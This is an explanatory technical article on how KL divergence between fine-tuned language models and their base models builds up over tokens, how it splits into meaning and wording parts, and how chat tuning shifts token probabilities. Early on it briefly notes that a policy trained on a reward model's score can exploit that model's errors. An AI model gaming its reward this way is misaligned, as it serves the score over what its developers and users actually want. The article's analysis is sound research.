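# How paraphrase, style and length inflate the KL divergence of fine-tuned language models

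## How divergence from a base model is counted over a whole output

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. Developers of language models use it to track how much a model has changed with further training, by comparing the probabilities that the new and old versions give to the same outputs. They make this comparison at each token (a word or a piece of one) and add up the results over the whole output. So a model that gives the same answers in different or more words can have a large divergence. Whether that part of the divergence is harmless depends on what the developer uses the measurement for.

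### The two models

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, including a special end symbol that stops the text. To produce an output, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws the end symbol. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of all the draws, including the end symbol, so the model also defines a probability distribution over complete outputs.

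Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model for a narrower purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use human comparisons between answers. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated an early form of RLHF on a version of GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Labelers picked the best of four continuations of a text. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of continuation the labelers picked, then trained the language model to produce text with high scores.

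The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Developers measure its divergence from a frozen model, called the base model or reference model. In RLHF, the base model is usually the supervised fine-tuned model that training started from, which already differs somewhat from the original pretrained network.

Why hold the policy near the base model at all? A reward model is a rough copy of human judgment, and a policy that trains on its score alone may end up exploiting its errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The standard RLHF objective therefore subtracts a charge for divergence:

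$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* an output, *r* the reward model's score and π the policy. The coefficient beta sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid and to preserve some variety in the outputs. In their experiments, the instructions asked labelers to judge style, so they also relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

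The policy that maximises the objective gives each output its base-model probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Under perfect optimisation, two outputs, such as two wordings of the same answer, therefore keep exactly their base-model odds relative to each other unless the reward model scores them differently. In practice, training is far from perfect and reward models do score wordings differently, so the odds can shift for either reason.

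### The definition and the chain rule

For a given prompt, the sequence-level KL is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the policy to its probability under the base model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

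KL divergence does not meet the formal requirements for a distance, as Lambert points out in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, though people in the field often call it "KL distance". For example, exchanging the two models changes the result. Drawing the outputs from the policy, as above, gives the reverse KL, which grows large where the policy puts substantial probability on outputs that the base model rarely produces. It increases much less when the policy omits outputs that the base model produces. If a policy drops half of the base model's probability mass and leaves the rest in proportion, the reverse KL is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the KL in the other direction is infinite.

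The same formula applies to a single next-token choice. Suppose that, after some text, the base model gives "big" and "large" probability 0.5 each, and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The per-token KL at that position is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats.

The chain rule connects the two levels. An output's probability is a product of next-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the log-ratio for the whole output is the sum of the log-ratios at each position. Now average over outputs drawn from the policy. The term at a given position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so everything later averages out. What remains is an average over the token at that position, given the text before it, and that average is by definition the per-token KL. Hence

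$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T(y)+1}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where *T*(*y*) is the number of tokens in the output and $y_{<t}$ is the text before position *t*. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, write out the proof for outputs of a fixed length. Outputs of varying length need slightly more care. Malagutti, Buinovskij and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks*, handle them by weighting the next-token divergence after each possible opening stretch of text by the probability that an output begins with that stretch.

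The extra term, the "+1", is the decision to stop, which can add a lot to the KL. If the base model would end the answer half the time at some point and the policy ends it only one time in a hundred, with the remaining options in unchanged proportions, the per-token KL there is 0.64 nats. That is more than the change from "large" to "big" added. A policy that has learned to write longer answers adds this KL at each natural stopping point it passes, on top of any KL from the extra text.

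The expectation is taken over the policy's own outputs, so contexts that the policy never reaches add nothing to the sum, however much the two models disagree there. An early choice in an output, such as opening with a numbered list, determines which contexts the later terms come from.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) state the same rule compactly in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. The total divergence equals the expected length, counting the end symbol, times the average divergence per token. The sum doesn't measure what each token contributed to the answer, so separating wording from meaning takes a further step.

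### What 0.05 nats a token adds up to

Suppose the per-token KL averages 0.05 nats. This is a mild change, about the same as shifting the probabilities of two words from 50–50 to 66–34. The sequence-level KL is then 15 nats over a 300-token answer and 45 nats over a 900-token answer. Even 15 nats is large for a whole output, because a log-ratio of 15 means that the policy gives the answer about 3.3 million times the probability that the base model gives it.

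With beta at 0.05, the penalties come to 0.75 and 2.25 units of reward.

| Length of answer | KL at 0.05 nats a token | Penalty at beta = 0.05 | Penalty at beta = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | 15 nats | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 900 tokens | 45 nats | 2.25 | 0.90 |

The size of a unit of reward depends on the reward model's scale. Ziegler and colleagues normalised theirs so that the base model's outputs had mean 0 and variance 1. On such a scale, the 900-token answer must score 1.5 standard deviations higher than the short one to come out level after the penalty. The example assumes a summed penalty and the same average divergence per token at both lengths, which may not hold for real models. Some developers divide the penalty by length because, as *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) notes, a fixed beta on a sum acts like beta times the length.

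These coefficients are realistic. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that human ratings were best at a coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. The poor result at 2 makes sense because the 300-token answer in the table would receive a penalty of 30 units.

### Estimating the sum from samples

Researchers estimate the sequence-level KL of two neural language models by sampling, because the exact sum runs over infinitely many possible outputs. A program draws an output from the policy, adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens under each model, and subtracts the base model's total from the policy's. This log-ratio is an unbiased estimate of the KL, so its average over many draws approaches the true value.

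An estimate from a single draw can be far from the true divergence, and it can be negative, although the true divergence never is. In the "big" and "large" example, drawing "big" gives +0.59 and drawing "large" gives −1.61. Weighting these by their probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, gives the true value of 0.37. A negative estimate means only that the sampled output was more likely under the base model than under the fine-tuned one.

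In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) use the chain rule to build a steadier estimator. They still draw outputs from the policy, but at each position they compute the exact KL over the whole vocabulary instead of using only the sampled token. The estimator is unbiased, cannot go negative and never has a higher variance than the plain log-ratio. To test it, they fine-tuned a GPT-2 model toward positive film reviews and drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. Both methods gave a divergence of 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the log-ratio and 0.11 for the new estimator.

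Another popular formula, due to John Schulman, adds a correction term to the log-ratio that keeps every estimate non-negative. In the same test it gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Amini and colleagues attribute the bias to numerical instability, and the spread to rare outputs that were far more probable under the base model than under the policy. A reported KL can therefore depend on the estimator as well as on the models.

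During training, even an accurate estimate of the divergence can push the policy in the wrong direction. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) examines the plain log-ratio and Schulman's formula, each either subtracted from the reward or added directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Only the plain log-ratio in the reward produced unbiased updates. When the plain log-ratio is added to the loss instead, its average effect on the policy is zero, so it does not restrain the policy. In fine-tuning runs on mathematics with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, two of the three biased arrangements led to instability or collapse. The third, Schulman's formula in the loss, trained stably and is common in reasoning work.

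### Three uses of the number

In RLHF, KL divergence was first used as a penalty. The reward model usually gives one score at the end of an output, while the KL penalty is applied to each token as beta times its log-ratio. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same beta but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, so for some experiments they set a target KL and adjusted beta during training. Their controller raised beta by up to 2 percent per update when the measured KL was above the target, and lowered it by up to the same amount when the KL was below.

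Their targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment, on continuations of 24 tokens. These work out to 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token, five to eight times the rate in the example above. Because every continuation had the same length, a target for the total also set the average per token. If a policy can choose its own length, a fixed total no longer sets that average, and the policy can stay under the total by writing less.

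Developers have since moved away from the controller. According to Lambert's 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, they now tend to use a small constant beta (0.05 in the open-source library open-instruct) or, for many reasoning models and agents, no KL penalty. The GLM-5 and Kimi K3 recipes both omit the penalty. Developers still monitor the KL when beta is zero, since a very large value usually indicates a bug or a broken model.

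When two training methods reach the same reward, researchers tend to judge the one with the lower KL from the base model as better. Amini and colleagues evaluated their estimator partly this way. They trained 18 models with it and 18 with the plain log-ratio, plotted reward against KL, and found that 76 percent of the models with the best trade-offs came from their method. Such comparisons treat every nat of KL as equivalent, wherever it arises, but length alone makes that doubtful. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which true quality begins to fall beyond a certain KL, and earlier work in which longer sequences accumulate disproportionately more KL. A single threshold may therefore mean different things for terse and wordy policies.

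Finally, some theorems use the divergence to limit how much a property of the model can change. Skobelev and colleagues prove one for variety, measured by how often two independent responses to a prompt coincide, or by how similar they are on a scale from 0 to 1. They show that a model and its target differ on this measure by at most the square root of the KL between them. (Their KL draws outputs from the target, and the chain rule holds in the same way.) The difference cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when the KL is below one nat. At 0.05 nats a token, the KL reaches one nat after 20 tokens, and at 300 tokens the bound is 3.9. The theorem is still true at that length, but it no longer rules anything out, even if all the divergence comes from the choice of synonyms.

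## Splitting the divergence into a part for meaning and a part for wording

Measuring how much of a divergence comes from synonyms requires deciding which outputs count as the same. This is easiest for software agents, because a program acts on the model's text, and we can check whether it does the same thing for two outputs. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) call that program, including its prompts and tools, the "harness". A model may request a database query by writing a JSON object (a common format for structured data) or a function call. If both strings run the same query with the same arguments, Mu and colleagues count them as one semantic action. They also count text that the harness cannot read as an action, labeled a failure, because leaving it out would change the policy under study.

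The probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that trigger it. Suppose a base model requests a certain query as JSON with probability 0.6, requests it as a function call with probability 0.2, and does something else with probability 0.2. After tuning, these probabilities are 0.05, 0.75 and 0.2. The KL divergence is 0.87 nats over strings but zero over actions, since both models request the query 80 percent of the time.

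Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) group ordinary answers in the same way in *Semantic Uncertainty*. In their example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is, is 0.94 nats over the three strings but only 0.33 over the two meanings. The other 0.61 nats are uncertainty about how to phrase "Paris". Kuhn and colleagues wanted to better predict when a model's answer is wrong, so they studied one model at a time. With two models, the same grouping splits the KL divergence between them into a part for meaning and a part for wording.

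### The identity

Sort the possible outputs into classes so that every output belongs to exactly one. Write *P*(*c* | *x*) for the total probability that the policy gives to class *c*, and *P*<sub>base</sub>(*c* | *x*) for the base model's total. The probability of an output is then the probability of its class times the probability of that wording within the class:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=P(c\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,c)$$

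The same holds for the base model. Dividing one equation by the other and taking logarithms turns the log-ratio into a sum of two log-ratios, one for the class and one for the wording. Averaging over outputs drawn from the policy gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})=\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_{\text{base}})+\mathbb{E}_{c\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)\Big]$$

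The first term is the meaning-level KL and the second is the wording KL. Mu and colleagues state this identity for semantic actions as a case of the chain rule, which also splits the KL into a sum over tokens. *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (2024) defines a related quantity, "semantic relative entropy", by mapping synonyms to a shared meaning.

Neither term can be negative, so the meaning-level KL never exceeds the sequence-level KL for any choice of classes. Bounds on rare harmful outputs use this inequality with only two classes. The wording term weights each class by the policy's own probability for it, so a change of phrasing in answers that the policy no longer gives adds nothing to the KL.

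The identity splits the total divergence, but it does not classify individual tokens as meaning or wording. For example, an answer that opens with "It's" could still end in "Paris" or "London". If the base model uses that opening mostly before "Paris", a change in how often the opening appears reflects a change in both phrasing and answer, and the per-token KL at the first position mixes the two.

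### An answer with forty choices of phrasing

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The base model assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the tuned model assigns 0.8 and 0.2. The meaning-level KL is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.1), or 0.044 nats.

Suppose also that either answer contains 40 points where two phrasings would work equally well. At each point, the base model gives both phrasings probability 0.5, while the tuned model gives one of them probability 0.9, independently of the other points. Each point then adds 0.368 nats, as in the earlier "big" and "large" example, for a total of 14.7 nats.

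| Part of the divergence | KL | Share of total | Penalty at beta = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of answer | 0.044 nats | 0.3% | 0.002 |
| 40 choices of phrasing | 14.7 nats | 99.7% | 0.74 |
| Whole output | 14.8 nats | 100% | 0.74 |

A 300-token answer accumulates about the same total at 0.05 nats a token. The meaning part is small, but it may be the part that matters, since the less common answer now appears twice as often. If the tuned model had swapped the two probabilities, from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the meaning-level KL would have been 1.76 nats, which is less than the contribution from five choices of phrasing. A total of 15 nats therefore doesn't show whether the answers have hardly changed or have reversed.

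Sampling noise makes the small meaning-level KL even harder to detect. The log-ratio of a single output in this example has a standard deviation of about 4.2 nats, almost all of it from phrasing. Averaging over 1,000 outputs reduces the standard error to 0.13 nats, which is still three times the meaning-level KL. A researcher using the plain log-ratio could hardly tell this tuned model from one with the same phrasing but the original model's answers.

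Real phrasing choices are not independent. If the tuned model chose each phrasing with the same frequency at each point but also tended to keep to one register throughout an answer, the wording KL would be higher than 14.7.

### Why the exact optimum keeps the base model's wording

Now put the identity into the KL-penalised objective, and assume that the reward *r*(*c*) depends only on the meaning:

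$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim P}[r(c)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_{\text{base}})-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)\Big]$$

The last term can only lower the total, and it is zero when the policy words each meaning exactly as the base model would. The policy can do this for any mix of meanings, so the best policy has a wording KL of zero. The other two terms then determine the mix of meanings by the earlier exponential rule, applied to classes of outputs instead of single outputs.

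In the example, with a beta of 0.05, moving from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2 is optimal if the second answer's reward is 0.04 higher than the first's. The best policy would make only that move, which produces a divergence of 0.044 nats. The tuned model's 40 altered phrasings add a further 0.74 to its penalty without increasing its reward.

A result that Mu and colleagues use for agents generalises this. When a policy makes a single decision, its penalised score falls short of the best possible one by beta times its KL divergence from the best policy. If the reward ignores wording, the best policy keeps the base model's wording, so each nat of wording KL lowers the penalised score by exactly beta without increasing the reward.

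Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) give a single-token version of the rule in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*. If "big" and "large" lead to equally valuable continuations, counting all later rewards and penalties, the two words keep the same odds relative to each other as in the base model.

A phrase can still become more or less common at this optimum. Suppose a base model answers correctly half the time, and begins 10 percent of its correct answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones with "I think", or 30 percent overall. A reward for correctness raises the share of correct answers to 90 percent without changing how either kind is phrased. The share of answers that begin with "I think" then falls to 14 percent. If we treat the phrase as part of the wording, the wording KL is zero despite this drop, so counts of favourite words cannot be used to measure it.

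According to Mu and colleagues, the result requires all outputs in a class to bring the same reward, the same consequences and the same discount on later rewards. A reward for particular tokens breaks the first condition, and a discount that depends on length breaks the third. The condition on consequences is easy to break by accident. If an agent's earlier outputs stay in its context, a JSON object and a function call that run the same query leave different text for the model to read later. A curt answer and a friendly one may also draw different replies from a user.

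### Three sources of wording KL

Wording KL therefore appears when one of the assumptions fails. The reward may favour a style or a length, training may fail to reach the optimum, or training may follow a different objective, as when a model learns from text that someone else wrote in different words. Each of the later cases, from chat tuning to forgetting, can be understood in terms of these three sources, and several involve more than one.

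Even a small reward for style can cause a large divergence. At the optimum, a gap in reward between two wordings multiplies their odds by exp(gap/β). A gap of 0.11 is enough to move an even choice to 90–10 when beta is 0.05, and a gap of 0.044 is enough when beta is 0.02. If a reward model favored one wording by this much at all 40 points, the optimal policy would diverge by the full 14.7 nats. At a beta of 0.05, it would gain 1.8 units of reward for a penalty of 0.74, so the divergence would improve the objective. Whether it is useful to the developer depends on whether people wanted that style or the reward model learned to reward it by mistake.

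Human judgments may contain preferences of this kind. Skobelev and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators favoured responses that were more probable under a base model, even among responses matched for correctness. A reward model that reproduced these judgments perfectly would then favour conventional phrasing. The effect on the policy depends on the probabilities the base model assigns to the different wordings. If the reward includes beta times the logarithm of the base-model probability, for instance, the optimal policy squares the base model's odds between two wordings, so a 60–40 choice becomes 69–31 and an even choice stays even.

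When the reward really is equal, imperfect training can still shift the odds. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, study training in which a program checks each output and gives every correct one the same reward. The algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of *K* outputs for a prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. For two correct outputs with current probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, they derive the expected change in the logarithm of their odds at each update:

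$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right]=\eta\,A^{+}K\,(p_1-p_2)$$

where η is the step size and *A*⁺ is the credit that each correct output receives. The more common output turns up more often in the samples, so it gets more of the upward pushes, and its lead grows. A rare output may get none. With eight samples, an output with a probability of 1 percent has only an 8 percent chance of appearing at all. In a small simulation with three correct outputs, even a policy that began with equal probabilities collapsed onto one of them, and chance decided which.

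This analysis leaves out the KL penalty and treats each "output" as a cluster of solutions that share a reasoning strategy. The derivation requires only equal rewards, so it should also hold for two phrasings of one answer, at least to the extent that a network can adjust their probabilities separately. Lochab and colleagues report that related work found similar biases with a KL penalty in place. That work, *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025), locates the biases specifically among correct outputs.

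A model may also be unable to represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests KL-controlled training on bigram policies, which choose each token by looking only at the one before it. For all eight random base models, training made nearly every output valid, but the variety of outputs fell towards zero. Other bigram policies were much closer to the target distribution, though one of the two used for comparison produced valid outputs only 43 percent of the time. Training sacrificed closeness to the target for validity. Large language models are far more flexible than bigram policies, so the experiment shows only that this failure can happen despite a KL penalty.

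A fine-tuned model can use a narrow range of phrasings without having any wording KL. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that when rewards are equal and the penalty is weak, the target distribution itself tends to be concentrated. If the base model phrases an answer one way 99 percent of the time, the optimal policy does too, so its phrasing varies very little and its wording KL is zero.

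Mu and colleagues tested how far a trained model can stray from an optimum that they could compute. They trained Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on simulated web tasks. Each available action had its own single token, so phrasing played no part in the outputs. Training under six different harnesses cut the squared error between the model's preferences among actions and the optimum by 69 to 90 percent. The researchers then changed only the form of the input, reversing the order of fields such as the task instruction and the page state. The optimal policy stayed the same by construction, but the action the model ranked highest changed at 52 percent of the states, and its success rate fell from 85.0 to 19.2 percent. Showing the action menu as a list, by contrast, left success at 86.0 percent. Although these changes were to the form of the prompt rather than the wording of the answer,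 a model that reacts so strongly to irrelevant form is unlikely to keep the base model's odds between phrasings merely because the optimum would.

The third source is supervised fine-tuning, which needs no reward. The loss covers every token of the example answers, so a model that fits them well learns the author's phrasing along with the facts.

Self-distillation can have a similar effect even when the examples are the model's own. In the version that Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, examine, a copy of the model reads a correct answer and then acts as teacher, and the student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities. They derive the exact optimum for this objective together with a KL penalty. Compared with the base model, the odds between two equally correct outputs change by a factor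 of

$$\exp\left(\frac{\Delta}{1+\beta}\right)$$

where Δ measures how much more the example answers raise the log-probability of the first output than that of the second, on average. An output that shares structure or style with the examples benefits. If Δ is 2 nats and beta is 0.05, the odds shift by a factor of 6.7, and raising beta twentyfold, to 1, still leaves a factor of 2.7. The ordinary KL-penalised objective would have left the odds unchanged. In their experiments, this preference narrowed more than phrasing. On a path-finding task with several valid routes, the self-distilled model explored fewer kinds of route than models trained with GRPO.

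### Where the line is hard to draw

For an agent, the harness determines whether two strings are the same action. Chat answers have no such built-in test, so a researcher has to choose one, and the choice affects the sizes of the meaning and wording terms. In the 40-phrasings example, the total is 14.8 nats whichever test is used. Suppose one of the 40 choices is between "is" and "is probably". If that counts as a difference in meaning, the meaning-level KL rises from 0.044 to 0.41 nats, and its share of the total from 0.3 to 2.8 percent. If ten of the 40 choices count, the share is 25 percent.

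Kuhn and colleagues count two answers as having the same meaning if each logically entails the other, given the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are grouped together. They had a smaller language model judge each pair, and it agreed with their own labels on 92.7 percent of answers from one question set and 95.5 percent from another. They note that theories of meaning are contested and advise care in comparing very different models. Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version may call for some of that care, since the two can differ a lot in style.

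The entailment test has trouble when answers differ in length. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, paired short correct answers, such as "It is Paris", with much longer ones that state the same fact in a full sentence. Entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29. General-purpose text encoders, which turn texts into lists of numbers to compare them, made the opposite mistake. They gave 0.91 to pairs of answers that were identical except for the key fact, so "Paris" and "Madrid" would have looked nearly alike. Hoche and colleagues picked pairs that would expose these weaknesses, so their results do not contradict the accuracy that Kuhn and colleagues reported.

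They instead use factual equivalence, under which two answers match if they give the same fact in response to the question. They trained an encoder to treat all correct answers to a question as one class, regardless of length or phrasing. The encoder improved the detection of unreliable answers in 120 of 126 comparisons with existing methods. If a model has only become wordier, an entailment test would tend to give a higher meaning-level KL than a factual equivalence test.

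Factual equivalence works well for questions with one short answer, but less obviously elsewhere. "It's Paris" and "I think it's Paris" name the same city, but the second sounds less certain, which matters to a reader who has to act on the answer. If developers want to know whether tuning has changed how confident a model sounds, hedging counts as part of the meaning. Tone is just wording in most factual answers, but it may be most of what a reply to someone in distress conveys. A flat refusal and a refusal that suggests where to find help are equivalent when counting harmful outputs, but not when measuring helpfulness.

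A very coarse grouping can be enough for a narrow purpose. Mu and colleagues compared five harnesses for coding agents by sorting outputs into broad categories such as inspecting files, modifying them, running commands and planning. Two quite different edits to a file would fall into the same category, but estimates based on these categories ranked the harnesses in the same order as their measured accuracy. A developer worried about a dangerous command would need much finer categories.

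Added detail raises a further problem, because the identity requires every output to belong to exactly one class. "Paris" and "Paris, on the Seine" may seem equivalent, and so may the second answer and one that adds a sentence about the river. After enough such additions, the answer is a short essay on the city, which few people would say means the same as "Paris". If equivalence is not transitive, the outputs do not divide into well-defined classes and the split has no definite value. The algorithm of Kuhn and colleagues assumes transitivity and compares each new answer with only one member of each existing class. Where the assumption fails, the classes can depend on the order in which the answers are processed.

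It is unclear whether length should count as part of the meaning or part of the wording. New facts add both length and information, whereas repetition and pleasantries add only length. But even padding matters to users who pay by the token or have little time to read. A researcher can avoid the choice by applying the chain rule once more, which gives separate terms for the meaning, the length given the meaning, and the wording given both.

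Suppose the base model writes a short version of an answer 70 percent of the time and a long one 30 percent, and tuning changes these to 20 and 80 percent. The choice of length then adds 0.53 nats. If the short version has 20 points of free phrasing and the long one has 60, each adding 0.368 nats as before, the expected KL from phrasing is 19.1 nats. It would be 11.8 if the tuned model had kept the base model's mix of lengths, so the shift toward longer answers adds another 7.4 nats through the extra places where the two models phrase things differently.

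## Chat tuning: which tokens change between a base model and its assistant version

A pretrained language model continues text. Given a user's question, it may repeat the question, add more questions, or answer in a form that few users would want. Chat tuning trains it to reply as an assistant, through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, often followed by RLHF. In this section the base model is the pretrained model, so the KL divergence covers every stage of chat tuning.

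### Ranking each token under the base model

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and tuned models one token at a time. They had the tuned model answer a question by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and recorded where the tuned model's token ranked in the base model's probabilities for the next token. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

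They compared three pairs of models with 7 billion parameters each:

- Llama-2 and Llama-2-Chat, which Meta trained with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF
- Llama-2 and Vicuna, a version with supervised fine-tuning only
- Mistral and Mistral-Instruct, also with supervised fine-tuning only

Across 1,000 test examples, 77.7 percent of Llama-2-Chat's tokens were unshifted and 14.5 percent were marginal. The remaining 7.8 percent were shifted, slightly more than the 5 to 7 percent range that Lin and colleagues give for the three pairs.

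Most of the shifted tokens were of a few kinds. Some open an answer politely ("Thank", "Hello", "Great question"), and others start a list ("Here are some", "1."). "However", "cannot" and "sorry" introduce warnings and refusals, and "Remember" tends to introduce a closing reminder. Words that carried facts were mostly unshifted. In an answer about a dog breed, for instance, "Chihuahua" and the figures for the breed's weight and length were also the base model's top choices.

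The average per-token KL between the two models was highest at the start of an answer and fell as the answer went on, while the base model's probability for the chosen token rose to near 1 toward the end. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model can continue much as the chat model would. Total KL therefore grows with length, but more slowly than in the earlier comparison of 300-token and 900-token answers.

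Lin and colleagues also tried to get the assistant style without tuning, by giving base models a prompt with general instructions and three example answers in that style. In their evaluation, base models with this prompt matched or surpassed Mistral-Instruct and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat. They concluded that chat tuning mainly teaches style and that the knowledge in the answers comes from pretraining. The models date from 2023, so the percentages may not hold for later assistants.

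### Why a rank is not a KL value

If most shifted tokens are stylistic, style probably accounts for much of the divergence, because each shifted position can add a lot. The base model gives its fourth-ranked token a probability of at most 0.25, so if the tuned model gives that token 0.9, the per-token KL is at least 0.95 nats. With Llama-2-Chat's percentages, a 300-token answer has about 23 shifted positions, which at that rate would add at least 22 nats.

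But the rank alone doesn't determine the KL. Suppose the base model gives four synonyms probabilities of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, and the tuned model gives the last one 0.28 and the others 0.24 each. The position counts as shifted, but its KL is 0.004 nats. If the tuned model instead raises the base model's top token from 0.5 to 0.99 and shrinks the other probabilities proportionally, the position counts as unshifted, and its KL is 0.64 nats.

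The same 300-token answer has about 233 unshifted positions. They would add 12 nats at an average of 0.05 nats each, but 70 nats at an average of 0.3, which is more than three times the 22 nats from the shifted positions. So we can't tell from the percentages which group contributes more. Lin and colleagues measured KL at each position, but they reported it by place in the answer rather than by kind of token. They also used one greedy answer to each question instead of averaging over randomly sampled answers.

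### Sharper choices among the same words

A tuned model can thus diverge from its base model without changing which token is most probable at any position, just by giving that token a higher probability. In *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Mohammadi (2024) measured how widely the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and its chat version spread probability across tokens. Each model continued the sentence "Steve is the CEO of a startup company" 100 times, for 64 tokens each time. Mohammadi computed the entropy at each token from the probabilities of the five most likely options. The mean was 1.48 bits for the base model and 0.96 for the chat model, out of a maximum of 2.32 bits when all five options are equally likely.

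How much KL does a drop in entropy cause? If the base model gives *m* equivalent words equal probability, the answer is exact:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})=\log m-H(\pi)$$

Here *H*(π) is the tuned model's entropy over those words and log *m* is the base model's, so the KL equals the entropy lost in tuning. In the earlier example, the even choice between "big" and "large" has an entropy of 0.69 nats and the 90–10 choice has 0.33. The unrounded entropies differ by 0.37 nats, which is the KL calculated in that example.

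When the base model already prefers one option, the KL also depends on whether tuning strengthens or reverses that preference. Moving a choice from 70–30 to either 90–10 or 10–90 lowers the entropy by 0.29 nats, but the KL is only 0.12 nats in the first case and 0.79 nats in the second.

Mohammadi's average entropies differ by 0.52 bits, or 0.36 nats, per token. If the base model had given all options equal probability at each step, this difference would amount to a KL of 108 nats over a 300-token answer. The true figure would be lower if chat tuning mostly strengthened existing preferences, and higher if it mostly favoured rarer words. It is also hard to derive a KL from these entropies because each model was continuing its own text and the calculation includes only five tokens. Still, they suggest that changes too small to alter the ranking of tokens could add up to a large KL.

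Some of the lost variety was in wording. When Mohammadi had each model complete "Grace Hopper was" 200 times, the chat model's texts fell into four clusters, while the base model's were spread out. A similarity score based on shared words averaged 0.35 for the chat model and 0.16 for the base model. The sample texts from both models were factually correct, so much of this difference is probably in phrasing, though the models may also have chosen different facts.

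The content narrowed too. Mohammadi asked both models to invent 100 customers, each with a review of a coffee machine. The base model's customers came from many countries and ranged in age from under 10 to nearly 70. The chat model's were all American, Chinese or Mexican and between 28 and 35. Its reviews were almost all positive and averaged 457 characters, compared with 109 for the base model. Any sensible way of grouping texts by meaning would take a customer's age and opinion into account, so not all of the fall in entropy can count as wording KL.

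### When a stylistic token decides the answer

Token counts can also make a change of meaning look like a change of style. Suppose a base model complies with a dangerous request 95 percent of the time and refuses 5 percent of the time, tuning reverses these figures, and only refusals begin with "Sorry", as all of them do. The first token then contributes 2.65 nats, all of which is meaning-level KL. After "Sorry", the base model would also go on to refuse, so every later token may be unshifted. A count would then include only one shifted token, the polite word "Sorry", even though tuning has changed the usual answer from compliance to refusal. Disclaimers raise a similar problem, since a sentence that begins with "However" may correct a false assumption in the question.

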